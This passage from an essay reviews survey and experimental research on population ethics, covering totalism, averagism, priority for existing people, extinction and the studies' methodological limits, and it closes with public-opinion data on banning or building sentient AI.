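The people who reflected gave more totalist answers. In Study 3c, they averaged 3.91 over the five comparisons for happy populations, compared with 3.36 for the people who followed their gut reaction. For unhappy populations, the averages were 4.00 and 3.65. In Study 3d, reflection raised the average from 3.33 to 3.91 for happy populations and from 2.73 to 3.03 for unhappy ones, although the second increase could be due to chance.

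The individual comparisons suggest that the move away from averagism under reflection wasn't just people becoming less sure of themselves and drifting towards the middle of the scale. When the gut-reaction group already favoured the better total, as they did for 100,000 people at +90, the group that reflected favoured it slightly more, whereas uncertainty would have pulled their scores towards the middle. Scores were higher under reflection in all 16 comparisons across the two studies, though these aren't independent tests, since each participant answered several questions.

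Still, the effect was modest, with the instructions accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's answers in each study. Every group received instructions, so it's unclear whether reflection made people more totalist or haste made them more averagist. Telling people not to trust their gut reaction blindly may also have hinted that it was wrong. In Study 3c, women gave more averagist answers than men when following their gut reaction (3.52 against 4.23), but not when reflecting. This gender difference did not appear in Study 3d.

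Caviola and colleagues suggest that many people, especially after careful reflection, may support "a broadly totalist position". That claim is stronger than the scores support. People who reflected ended up near the midpoint in Study 3c and in the happy half of Study 3d, and they still clearly favoured the better average in the miserable half. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say more cautiously that reflection need not always favour the total, and that people might focus on the total intuitively when it is easier to see than the average.

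### Good in general, worse in the particular case

At the end of Study 3d, participants answered a more general question about how good or bad it is for new happy people to come into existence if they are less happy than the current average. On average, participants thought it was good (4.85, on a scale where 4 means neither good nor bad). Those in the unhappy version thought it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if those people would be less unhappy than the average (3.31).

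These answers are totalist, but the same people had just leaned averagist when comparing civilizations. 27% of participants in the happy version and 35% in the unhappy version gave a totalist answer to the general question and averagist answers to the specific ones. People who gave more totalist answers to the general question also tended to give more totalist answers to the specific ones, but the correlations were weak (0.31 and 0.18).

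Part of the conflict in the answers about happy people may come from what participants pictured, since the general question did not say how far below the average the newcomers would be. Someone who imagined people at +90 could welcome them and still object to people at +10, as participants did on average in the specific comparisons. This can't explain the answers about unhappy people, because participants preferred the larger miserable civilization at all three levels.

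Caviola and colleagues think the two questions direct attention to different things. The general question is about the added people, so participants consider whether those lives are good or bad in themselves. When participants compare two civilizations, they judge each one as a whole, and a civilization where everyone is at −100 looks worse than one where only half are. Asking people to reflect may have a similar effect to the general question, by leading them to consider what the larger civilization adds.

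Participants rejected something like the Sadistic Conclusion when they considered the general principle, but came close to accepting it when given particular numbers. In one sense, this is the reverse of what Reinstein says alarmed the anonymous economist, which was that ordinary people might accept it "when thinking abstractly". But both questions are abstract compared with anything in ordinary life. The general question also always came after three comparisons, so some participants may have changed their minds along the way.

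Changing one sentence in Study 3d could help show why participants gave averagist answers. Half of the participants would compare two separate civilizations, as before. The other half would read that the 1,000 people at −100 already exist, then judge whether adding another 1,000 at −90 would make the world better. The totals and averages would be the same in both versions. If the second group objected to the additional people, the averagist answers in Study 3d would be due more to the side-by-side comparison than to a belief that adding slightly less miserable people improves a miserable world.

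## Do people put those who already exist first?

Many people probably put those who already exist first, but the evidence is indirect, and most of it has other explanations. The experiments on added lives suggest that people generally welcome a new happy person, but they don't show whether people would accept making an existing person worse off to create one.

None of the researchers discussed below asked participants to choose between creating a happy life and saving or helping a living person, and neither did Spears or Caviola and colleagues. Allanson and Robson came closest, in the rounds where one of the two groups sharing the budget did not exist yet. But in their results, a participant who kept the money for the living could look like someone with a critical level.

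The indirect evidence is easy to misread because several preferences can look like putting existing people first. People might prefer helping someone now to helping someone later, favour those who will exist whatever we do over those who will exist only if we create them, or care more about a particular person than about an unknown one. Person-affecting views concern only whether someone's existence depends on the choice, so a good test has to hold constant when people are helped and whether they are identified.

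### Two kinds of reason

In *Saving Lives vs Creating Lives* (2022), the philosopher Chappell suggested how adding happy lives could be good while existing people still come first. He thinks we have much stronger reason to pay for bednets, which save young children from malaria, than for fertility treatment, which leads to extra children being born. A totalist who sets side effects aside has to treat saving a life and creating an equally good one as the same. Chappell thinks we have an impersonal reason to do either, because it is good for there to be more happy life, but that an existing child also gives us a reason to act for that child's sake.

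He extends the extra reason to future people who will exist whatever we decide, so being alive today has no special status in his view.

In a comment on the essay, Ariel Simnegar expressed the proposal as the fraction of our reason to help an existing person that is impersonal. A totalist puts this fraction at 1, and someone who sees no reason to create happy people puts it at 0. Chappell replied that he would be most comfortable around 0.5, but could easily be swayed to anything from about 0.2 to 0.8. We have as much reason to save one happy life as to create two equally happy lives if the fraction is 0.5, or five if it is 0.2.

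The four-person world shows how this fits both beliefs. Raising the fourth person from 2 to 6 gives 4 points to somebody who already exists. For someone with an impersonal share of 0.5, creating the fifth person at 7 counts for 7 × 0.5, or 3.5 points. They would therefore see a reason to create the fifth person, but a slightly stronger one to help the fourth. If their share were above about 0.57 (4 ÷ 7), they would create the fifth person instead.

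Chappell is describing reasons for acting, and he allows that the special reasons to care about existing people may not affect how good the world is. Someone who agrees with him could judge two outcomes equally good and still feel bound to choose the one that helps existing people. He also thinks this priority applies only before the choice. Once a child exists, we may have as much reason to be thankful that someone created her as that someone saved her. Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare two finished worlds, so their method could miss this priority altogether.

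His own example would make a poor survey question, though, because people may choose bednets over fertility treatment for several reasons. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, pointed out that saving a life also prevents the suffering of dying and the grief of other people. Chappell adds that death may be bad partly because it cuts off a person's plans and projects, although he thinks this explanation has limits.

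### When a choice changes who is born

If existing people and people who will exist anyway come first, helping a child who will be born anyway should count for more than arranging for a healthier child to be born instead. Doolabh and colleagues tested something close to this by asking 763 people how to reduce the number of babies born with disabilities caused by Zika. Mosquito repellent would protect children who were going to be born anyway. Contraception would let women delay pregnancy, so different children would be born later, at lower risk.

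Before reading about the non-identity problem, 52% of participants preferred repellent and 37% preferred contraception. Reading about it moved the average only from 4.26 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Most of the change came from people who had preferred contraception and afterward had no preference.

Few participants said that the identity of the children mattered to them. After the explanation, 135 people mentioned the issue in their written comments. Of these, 116 said it had not influenced their choice, five said it had influenced them somewhat, and 14 said it was decisive. The most common reason for preferring repellent, mentioned by 36% of those who preferred it, was that contraception would limit women's reproductive freedom.

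The design isolates the relevant preference well. All the children were in the future, and nobody could have known which ones either programme had helped, so the options did not differ in timing or anonymity. But many participants assumed that one programme would work better, although the researchers had told them that both were equally effective. The sample was also unusual, since participants had answered an advertisement in *Aeon*, an online magazine that covers philosophy, and half had graduate degrees. Finally, Doolabh and colleagues asked about replacing one child with another, whereas Chappell's example involves an additional child.

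Economists and philosophers have also tried to observe how people behave. In the dictator game, a participant receives a dollar and decides how much to give to a stranger. Kopec and Bruner changed the game so that there were eleven possible recipients, each assigned a different amount from nothing to a dollar. A participant who gave 30 cents instead of 10 would benefit a different stranger, and the one assigned 10 cents could never have received more. The strangers who weren't selected never learned about the game. The design imitates a policy that determines who will exist, because nobody who ends up with little would have done better under another choice.

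Participants gave away 15.5% of the money in this version, compared with 23.8% in the ordinary game. In this version 45% kept everything, compared with 32% in the ordinary game. Kopec and Bruner concluded that the non-identity problem could weaken people's motivation to act on climate change. However, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, suspected that the number of recipients explained the result. People often give less when more people are in need, and a gift to one of eleven strangers cannot make everybody equal.

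They therefore added a third version, in which a computer picked one of the eleven strangers at random after the participant had decided how much to give. The 823 American participants played all three versions in random order. In each person's first game, average giving did not differ reliably between versions, and if anything people gave slightly more when the amount determined the recipient. Across all three games, people gave about a cent less in each version with eleven strangers than in the ordinary one.

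That small drop seems to come from having many possible recipients. One result is evidence against this explanation: participants were less likely to split the dollar equally when the amount determined the recipient than when the recipient was chosen at random. The gap was only 2.5 percentage points, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about 3% of the time.

Comparing the ordinary game with the random one comes close to testing whether people favour a fixed recipient over an unidentified one. Comparing the random game with Kopec and Bruner's game tests whether people care less about someone when their own choice determines whether that person is involved. But all of these strangers were alive, as Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota acknowledge, so neither comparison tests whether people care less about someone when their choice determines whether that person exists.

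Both research teams also asked about Parfit's Depletion case, in which using up natural resources now leaves future people worse off but also changes which people are born. About 81% of participants in Doolabh and colleagues' survey thought this would harm people. Most of Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota's participants agreed that we can harm future generations in this way, and agreement was higher after they had read the philosophical argument that we can't. These answers count against the strictest person-affecting view, which considers only people whose existence doesn't depend on the choice, unless participants didn't accept that different people would be born. The answers are compatible with Chappell's view that we have an impersonal reason to want future lives to go well, whoever lives them.

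### The deaths or the lost future?

Extinction is a harder case for him because it would kill everyone alive and also prevent every later life. He says that an enormous number of weak reasons to create people adds up to an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's to test whether the public agrees. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80%, or between 80% and 100%.

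In a world of eight billion people, a catastrophe that kills 80% of them kills 6.4 billion. Extinction would kill the other 1.6 billion and also prevent all future lives. If we treat each death as the loss of a whole life, those future lives have to make up a difference of 4.8 billion for the second loss to match the first. With an impersonal share of 0.2, each future life counts a fifth as much, so 24 billion happy future lives would be enough, about three times the present population. Schubert and his co-authors quote an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he calls conservative, that there could be at least 10,000 trillion future human lives.

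Yet only about one in five participants thought the final 20% made the greater difference. The researchers also gave other participants altered versions of the question, with these results.

| Version of the catastrophe | British sample: final 20% matters more | American sample: final 20% matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
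| Leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Kills people, with a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Kills people, and survivors' descendants would have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, so many people had probably not been thinking about the future. If so, their first answers don't show that they had compared possible people with existing ones and judged them less important. After reading that the future would be long and happy, most participants gave the answer that Chappell's view implies.

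However, something other than the happy lives may have persuaded them, since the same version of the question also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), other Americans rated the loss of human progress among the strongest reasons for thinking extinction bad. The failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who die also ranked highly. In another survey by Schubert and colleagues, people who thought that a new happy person improves the world were more likely to call extinction bad, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

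Nobody dies in the infertility version, so if participants had overlooked the future only because the deaths distracted them, most of them should have seen total infertility as uniquely bad. Fewer than half did, and in the American sample the increase over the original version could be due to chance. Participants may have been thinking about what infertility would mean to people who want children, and by that measure the first 80% is again a larger loss than the last 20%.

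These experiments can't separate a preference for the present from a preference for existing people, because the lives lost to extinction are both in the future and merely possible. Rankings of extinction against other problems have the same limitation. In one survey by Coleman and colleagues, Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight priorities for society, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The researchers suggest that people might care more about relieving current suffering than about safeguarding humanity's future, but say they did not examine this rigorously.

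Preventing extinction would also save everyone alive at the time, so a person who cared only about existing people could still rank it first. Many participants may have ranked it lower because they thought extinction was unlikely. In a separate survey, Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century. When asked how high that chance would have to be for preventing extinction to become the top priority, their median answer was 30%.

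The rankings are also unstable. In January 2023, Americans averaged +0.54 on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise a current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing the risk of extinction). In March, a different American sample averaged −0.68 on a very similar question. Both figures come from people given no special training or prompting.

### Lives saved now or later

Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) note that policy-makers commonly assume the public cares much more about its own welfare than about that of future generations. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney 1994), a survey of about 3,000 American households. In a typical question, the government could afford only one of two equally expensive pollution programmes. One would save 100 lives now, and the other would save 200 lives in 25 years. The researchers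 varied the numbers and the delay to find out how many later lives people thought equal to one life today.

For the median respondent, the answer was 2.3 lives after a delay of five years, 6 after 25 years and about 45 after 100 years. Some people hardly responded to the numbers. 47% chose to save 100 people today over 7,000 people 100 years later. Roughly 10% preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

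A strong preference for existing people doesn't seem to explain the ratio of 45 to 1, even though almost nobody alive now will be alive in a century. The median respondent already wanted more than twice as many lives saved after a delay of five years, and nearly everyone who could be saved in five years' time is alive today. The ratio rose by about 7% a year over the first 25 years, but by less than 3% a year over the next 75, when more and more of those saved would be people not yet born. If participants had given a large bonus to existing people, the ratio should have risen faster as the beneficiaries changed from living people to unborn ones.

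Cropper and colleagues asked people in the Washington area who always chose the present to explain why. About 32% said that it is better to live day by day, 31% that new technology would save people in the future, and 15% that the future is uncertain. Only the first reason is clearly a preference for the present itself. A respondent who expects a cure for pollution-related cancer thinks that future people will need less help from us, not that they matter less.

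The wording of the question affects the answers here too. When 401 people answered different versions of such questions, their answers to many of the versions showed no preference for present generations over future ones. Wordings differ in whether they remind people that the future is uncertain.

People also express a lot of concern for future generations when they don't have to give anything up. In a 2025 Ipsos poll cited by Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota, only 13% disagreed that if people like them did not act now on climate change, they would be failing future generations.

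The life-saving surveys show, at most, that people prefer saving lives now to saving lives in the future. Both programmes save people who would exist anyway, and Chappell's view gives such people the same status whenever they live. If the public values a life in 100 years only 1/45 as much as a life today, his two kinds of reason can't explain it.

### A more direct test

Simnegar's comment describes two cases that would make a much better comparison than bednets and fertility treatment. In one, a woman wants a child, and you use an artificial womb to create an infant for her. In the other, a woman has just given birth, and you save her baby from a painless death from a genetic defect. Both women benefit equally, and a newborn has no plans that death would interrupt. Simnegar felt little or no preference between the two, while Chappell thought we have somewhat more reason to save the baby.

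Even here, people could choose to save the existing baby without putting existing people first. If they create a new one instead, the existing baby dies, and her very short life lowers average well-being. An averagist would save her for that reason alone, and participants in the American experiments often leaned towards averagism.

A researcher could avoid this problem by returning to the world of a million people at 0. Participants would imagine choosing between raising one of those people from 0 to +20 and creating a new person. They would then say how happy the new person would have to be before they would choose to create that person. Their answers would give the impersonal share directly.

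| View | Happiness at which creating the new person is as important as helping the existing one |
|---|---|
| Totalism (an impersonal share of 1) | 20 |
| Averagism | Just over 20 |
| Chappell, with an impersonal share of 0.8 | 25 |
| Chappell, with an impersonal share of 0.5 | 40 |
| Chappell, with an impersonal share of 0.2 | 100 |
| No reason to create happy people (a share of 0) | No level is high enough |

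Answers clustered around 20 would be evidence against Chappell's view as a description of what people believe. So would a widespread refusal to create the new person at any level, even among people who think adding a happy person is good. Those people would be giving existing people absolute priority, whereas Chappell thinks enough happiness for possible people can outweigh a benefit to an existing one.

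An answer of 40 would not prove him right, because someone with a critical level of 20 would also give it (40 − 20 = 20). Halving the existing person's benefit to 10 would distinguish the two views, because someone with an impersonal share of 0.5 would then answer 20, while someone with a critical level of 20 would answer 30.

The researcher would need a second group of participants, who are told that the person at 0 has not been born but certainly will be, whatever they choose. Chappell's view predicts that both groups would answer the same way. If the second group were much more willing than the first to create the new person instead, participants would be favouring people who are alive now, rather than everyone who is certain to exist.

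## How much do these answers tell us about what people believe?

The population studies show fairly reliably that happiness, suffering and the number of people all affect how participants judge a world. They are much less reliable for estimating how many people hold any particular view, and some participants may not have had a settled view.

### Who answered

All nine experiments by Caviola and colleagues used American participants, as did Spears's study of the asymmetry. Eight of the nine were open only to MTurk workers who had completed at least 500 earlier tasks. These were practised survey-takers, with an average age of around 38. The researchers paid them 35 to 45 cents each, and participants told to "think long and hard" received no more than that.

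Spears defends MTurk because its workers are more varied than the university students in traditional experiments, and because classic findings from behavioural economics also appear there. This is reassuring evidence that the workers pay attention, but weaker evidence that they share the moral views of the whole country. In Study 1a, liberals asked for somewhat more happiness than conservatives, and women asked for more than men, so the 75% average depends partly on who took the survey.

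Only a few researchers have worked on these questions. Caviola also co-wrote the surveys on extinction and one of the two on Zika. Effective Altruism Funds and the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Althaus worked, paid for the nine experiments. There is little sign that these ties shaped the results. The researchers published their data, registered their plans for seven of the nine in advance, and reported a symmetry between happy and unhappy newcomers that they had not predicted.

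Allanson and Robson's British budget task was too different from the American ones for a fair comparison of the countries, but Schubert and colleagues asked people in both countries the same questions about extinction. In every version, the British were more likely than the Americans to say that the final 20% mattered more, by 4 to 18 percentage points. If two rich English-speaking countries can differ that much, it would be unwise to assume that the American figures hold in Nigeria or Japan.

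Answers to other philosophical questions have been similar across countries. *Conflicting Intuitions* (Knobe, 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 people in which about half said that someone could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything, and the split was similar in every region of the world. But people's experience of large families, crowding and poverty varies a great deal between countries, which could easily influence what they think about adding people to the world.

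### Equal totals and the meaning of zero

Participants in Study 3b chose between a civilization of 4,000 people at +60 and one of 6,000 people at +40, then answered questions that checked whether they understood the comparison. While 80% correctly said which civilization had the higher average, only 47% said that the two totals were equal. When asked to calculate the first civilization's total, 35% of participants in the happy version and 26% in the unhappy version got it right.

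The most common mistake makes the study harder to interpret. More than a third of participants gave the totals as 60 and 40, apparently without multiplying by the number of people. Someone who believes those totals would think the happier civilization also has more happiness in total. A totalist could therefore choose it because of this mistake, and the researchers would count them as an averagist.

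The participants who answered all the checks correctly also preferred the better average, which is good evidence that the mistake did not produce the result. However, this group was much smaller, with at most about 150 people in the happy version and 100 in the unhappy one. They could do the sum when asked, but they may not have done it before choosing.

In Study 3c, some recruits misunderstood the happiness scale. When asked how a person at level 0 feels, 159 of 622 answered incorrectly. The right answer was "neither good nor bad", but 96 of the 159 said extremely unhappy and 46 said extremely happy. Someone who took 0 to mean extreme misery and +100 to mean bliss would see +50 as a middling life. They might sensibly prefer a thousand blissful people to a billion at +50 without caring especially about average happiness.

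The researchers excluded these 159 people, along with two others. Those who remained probably meant what their answers appear to mean, but they are a more careful group than the public. If careful people favour totals more, for instance, excluding the rest will make the public look more totalist than it is.

Caviola and colleagues report that the pattern was the same when they included the participants they had excluded, so the exclusions did not create the main findings. But this check is weaker than it sounds, because three-quarters of the full sample were already in the main analysis. The excluded participants' answers would be more informative on their own. If people who misread the scale answered just like everyone else, the answers might have little to do with the happiness levels in the question.

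Some people excluded from other studies may not have been confused. In Study 3d, 67 recruits refused to accept that lives below zero are not worth living. Caviola and colleagues themselves mention Van Gogh, whose life many people would call worth living even if it contained more suffering than happiness. According to Reinstein, the anonymous economist who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal called such acceptance tests "a double-edged sword" because they remove people who may have a good reason to reject the researchers' assumption.

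These exclusions are necessary for testing whether people apply something like averagism to bad lives, since some participants think the lives are good. But an estimate of what share of the public would accept a larger miserable population has to include those participants, because their disagreement about whether the lives are bad affects the answer. The pattern in Study 3d was the same with everyone included.

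### An average that describes nobody

Two invented samples show how much information an average can leave out. In each, ten people rate adding a happy person and adding an unhappy person on the seven-point scale from Study 2a, where 4 is the midpoint.

| Invented sample | Happy newcomer | Unhappy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| First sample: five people answer | 4 | 2 |
| First sample: the other five answer | 7 | 3 |
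| **First sample: average** | **5.5** | **2.5** |
| Second sample: five people answer | 5 | 3 |
| Second sample: the other five answer | 6 | 2 |
| **Second sample: average** | **5.5** | **2.5** |

Both samples have the same symmetrical averages, with each newcomer 1.5 points from the midpoint. But in the first sample, half the people hold the strict asymmetry, and the other half care three times as much about the happy newcomer as about the unhappy one. In the second, everyone weighs the two newcomers equally.

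The real participants in Study 2a were between these extremes. For each person, we can calculate how much further their rating of the happy newcomer is from the midpoint than their rating of the unhappy one. The standard deviation of that difference is 2 points in the first sample, 0 in the second, and about 1.4 in the real data. So the published symmetry describes the group, and probably many of its members, but not all of them.

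The economist accused Caviola and colleagues of "a statistical fallacy" for turning averages into statements about what "people believe". This is too harsh a verdict on the whole paper, because most of the experiments tested whether changing the question changes the answers, and averages are a good way to find that out. The mistake is to read an average as a typical person's opinion. For example, an average answer of three happy people for each unhappy one doesn't mean that many participants thought a world requires exactly that ratio.

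Shares of participants are more informative, provided the categories match the views. In Study 3d, Caviola and colleagues counted people as strict totalists only if they chose 7, and as strict averagists only if they chose 1. Fewer than half of participants chose 1 or 7 in any of the three comparisons, so the researchers concluded that most people mix the two principles. But 7 meant the larger civilization was "much better". Adding 1,000 people at +10 to 1,000 people at +100 raises the total by only a tenth, so a strict totalist could reasonably choose 5. It would be better to count the participants who were on the same side of the midpoint in all three comparisons, which anyone could do with the published data.

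### Did the studies force people to think like utilitarians?

The broadest objection from The Unjournal's economist was that participants had to answer within a utilitarian framework, whatever they thought of it. In the published evaluation, the economist complained that this framework leaves out crucial parts of human flourishing and asked whether the answers were "meaningful moral intuitions or merely random behavior".

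The answers in Studies 2a and 2b were not random. In all three worlds, participants rated the happy newcomer highest, the neutral one lower and the unhappy one lowest, an order that random clicking would not have produced.

In Study 2b, 376 people passed the other checks, and seven of them chose the option for those who found the question senseless or did not know the answer. Caviola and colleagues therefore say that over 98% considered the question sensible. The researchers had already excluded 26 people, some of whom had rejected the happiness scale. Even if we count all 26 as objectors along with the seven, that is about 8% of the 402 recruits.

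However, people can understand a question that still leaves out much of what they care about. Anyone who thought that the two worlds could not be ranked had no accurate answer to choose. Caviola and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two things can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good.

The economist suggested that participants may have said what seemed socially appropriate, since they had never had to choose between populations and earned nothing extra for a correct answer. This would affect the level of the ratings more than the differences between groups that saw different versions. The finding that a newcomer matters more in an empty world is therefore safer than the finding that people reject neutrality, which depends on how far the ratings are above 4. Comparing the happy newcomer with the neutral one helps a little,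 but a wish to sound kind would presumably raise the happy person's rating more.

The objection about the framework applies most strongly to the labels researchers give the answers. If worlds differ only in happiness and population size, participants can respond only to those two things. Their answers show that both matter to them, but they don't rule out that other things matter too. Caviola and colleagues accept that many people also value things like knowledge and beauty, but still suggest that people apply "a broadly utilitarian cost-benefit analysis" when they judge outcomes.

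Other research gives reasons to doubt that description. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, argue that moral judgments are generally non-utilitarian, citing people's views on income distributions, healthcare and punishment. Kahane, Everett and colleagues, including Caviola (2018), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, see little reason to think that ordinary people use explicit ethical theories, although their judgments may partly match what a theory recommends. So calling a participant's answer "totalist" describes the answer but gives little indication of how the participant reached it.

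### Two intuitions in one person

Reporting shares instead of averages still assumes that each participant has one view. Knobe thinks this is often false. He argues that when a survey on an old philosophical problem produces a split, many individuals are drawn to both answers and pick one only because the survey requires it, although we naturally imagine two groups of people with different intuitions.

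One of his examples is the Ship of Theseus. The owner of a ship replaces its planks one at a time, and later somebody builds a second ship out of the old planks. When researchers made people in 22 countries choose which ship was the original, a majority usually chose the repaired ship and a large minority chose the rebuilt one. Dranseika then added the option that it makes sense to call either ship the original, and most participants chose that.

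Knobe describes the overall evidence as moderate, which seems about right. People may readily grant that a claim "makes sense" without being drawn to believe it. In another of his examples, most participants agreed with statements that acting on your own values is enough to make a decision up to you, and also with statements that it is not enough. Those who agreed more with the first set also tended to agree more with the second. Conflicting intuitions would explain this, but so would a habit of agreeing with any statement on a questionnaire.

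None of his evidence comes from population ethics, but the idea fits the results of Study 3d, where about three in ten participants gave averagist answers to the specific questions and then a totalist answer to the general one. Judgments about free will show a similar pattern. *Experimental Philosophy*, an encyclopedia article by Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), reports that people tend to say free will is compatible with determinism when they read about a particular person's act, and to say the opposite when the description is abstract. In both cases, though, participants may simply have understood the two questions differently.

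If Knobe is right about population ethics, the percentages matter less than they seem. In Spears's surveys, the share of people who counted a child's happiness in favour of having the child was nearly four in five with one wording and about half with another. We need not ask which wording gives the true share of people who have the intuition of neutrality, because most people might have both that intuition and an opposing one, and the wording might determine which one their answers reflect. A philosopher who defends neutrality could then say that the public shares the intuition, even if a majority answers against it.

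A survey could test this fairly easily. Participants would rate two statements on separate pages: that a new happy life makes the world better, and that a world is no better for having one more happy person in it. They would also rate contradictory pairs on which hardly anyone feels torn, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France." People who agree with both statements about happy lives, but not with both statements in the other pairs, probably do have conflicting intuitions.

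### What an intuition is evidence for

The most straightforward use of the surveys is to check what philosophers say other people believe. If a philosopher writes that common sense is neutral about creating happy lives, ordinary people's answers are direct evidence about that claim, even if those people are wrong about ethics.

It is harder to say what the answers show about ethics itself. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* appeals to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together. On this approach, philosophers whose conclusions conflict with public opinion have reason to check their arguments, but the public may still be wrong.

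Spears wants to go further and give some answers less weight because of how people arrive at them. He relies on Greene (2014), who argues in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* that a better understanding of moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. Greene thinks automatic reactions are useful where evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to shape them, but that we should rely more on deliberate reasoning for unfamiliar problems, where this hasn't happened. Spears counts population ethics as unfamiliar, and concludes that we should discount the asymmetry if it is mainly an automatic reaction.

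The argument needs evidence that reflection leads people away from the asymmetry, but Spears's own data support this only weakly. It also isn't obvious that his case is unfamiliar, since people have always had to decide whether to have another child and have strong cultural traditions about it. Knowing in advance how happy the child will be is strange, but the principle applies much better to a choice between a thousand people at +100 and a billion at +50.

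Deliberate reasoning can also go wrong. Caviola and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer saving a large proportion of a small group partly because of mistakes in deliberate thinking. Even when reflection produces answers that increase total welfare, those answers don't clearly support consequentialism. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* points out that nearly all deontologists, who believe in duties that can forbid the best outcome, allow exceptions when enough is at stake. People who choose to maximise welfare may just make such exceptions more readily.

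Reasoning also has to start somewhere. In his reply to Aaron, Spears contrasts the asymmetry with principles that he thinks have both robust intuitive support and good arguments, such as the principle that a change is an improvement if it is better for everyone. But he says in a footnote that he bases the claim of intuitive support on informal experience with population experts, and that he expects careful experiments to agree. Philosophers supported the asymmetry the same way before he tested it. His principles may well do better in a survey, and the independent arguments for them would still count if they didn't. But until someone runs that survey, he is holding the asymmetry to a stricter standard than his own principles.

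Caviola is more cautious. He warns against basing policy on the answers, because most people have never thought about these questions, often contradict themselves and may change their minds after more thought. He and his colleagues say in their paper that it is too early to draw practical ethical conclusions. They suggest dealing with the contradictions either by finding and discarding the intuitions that come from unreliable thinking, or by accepting that we are conflicted and remaining uncertain about which theory is right. They also mention mathematical results suggesting that no theory of population ethics can be both consistent and intuitive. If so, people would have to give up some strong intuition even if a survey measured their views perfectly.

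## What does the public say about creating minds in computers?

In the longest-running survey on the subject, most Americans say they would support a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. When other researchers asked a similar question in a different way, fewer than a third agreed. Neither group of researchers told people that the new minds would be happy, so we can't compare these answers directly with the ratings of happy newcomers that Caviola and colleagues collected. Someone who opposes digital minds may fear for humans, fear for the minds themselves, or doubt that a computer could feel anything.

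### Support for a ban

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation focused on digital minds, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey since 2021. In the newest published results, from November and December 2024, 66% of 1,099 adults recruited to match the US census supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Pauketat and her colleagues advise caution about trends in the survey, but chance is unlikely to explain an eight-point rise in samples of this size.

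The percentages include people who only "somewhat" agreed and leave out anyone who chose "No opinion". The share of all adults who want a ban is therefore lower than 66%, perhaps much lower, since many people have no view on this subject.

A higher figure of 69%, also from 2023, comes from a one-time supplement in which the Sentience Institute asked mainly about AI safety, risks and regulation. People who have just answered several questions about the dangers of AI may be more willing to ban some of it. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave in 2025, but the institute does not appear to have published that wave's results on a ban.

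In the 2023 surveys, 71% also agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. People can consistently want both a ban and respect, just as someone can want breeders to stop producing dogs that struggle to breathe and still insist that people treat the existing dogs well. Support for a ban is therefore weak evidence of how much people would care about a digital mind once it existed.

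In 2024 the researchers also put their questions to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, using the platform's "Representative Sample" option. Only 57% of them supported a ban. They also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. They had more experience with AI (64% had talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other sample), but differences in experience and demographics explained very little of the gap in moral concern. Researchers who use Prolific therefore can't fix the problem just by reweighting their samples. Caviola and colleagues used Prolific for their experiment with the empty world. Their participants may have had typical views on population, but the platform's label doesn't guarantee that.

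### Should anyone build them?

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults from Prolific and 582 AI researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Only about 6% of the researchers invited took part. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that an AI with subjective experience would have its own perspective, from which it might see or hear things, or feel pleasure or pain.

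Each person rated a random seven of the 14 statements, so about 384 people rated each one, and the percentages for the public below could easily be off by five points. The remaining respondents were neutral or didn't know.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree | Public: disagree | AI researchers: agree | AI researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
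| Developers should actively try to build it | 27% | 46% | 41% | 33% |
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | 15% | 66% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 14% | 46% | 25% |

The public leaned against building such systems but also against a government ban. Many people think a company shouldn't do certain things but don't want a law against them, so a question about a ban is a poor measure of whether people think creating these minds would be bad.

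The gap between the 31% who supported a ban here and the 57% who did in the AIMS questions on Prolific is still surprising, since both surveys took place in the same country, on the same platform and in the same year. Part of the gap arises because Dreksler and colleagues included people who didn't know or neither agreed nor disagreed in the total. Among those who took a side, 43% supported a ban. The wording is the most likely explanation for the remaining 14 points. "Sentient AI" may remind people of films about rebellious machines more than "AI systems with subjective experience" does, particularly when the researchers have just defined the term. Dreksler and colleagues also included statements both for and against building such systems, which might discourage people from agreeing with whatever they read.

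Both surveys are about two years old. People have since had much more contact with capable AI, so their views may have shifted in either direction.

### Less than an animal, about the same as a company

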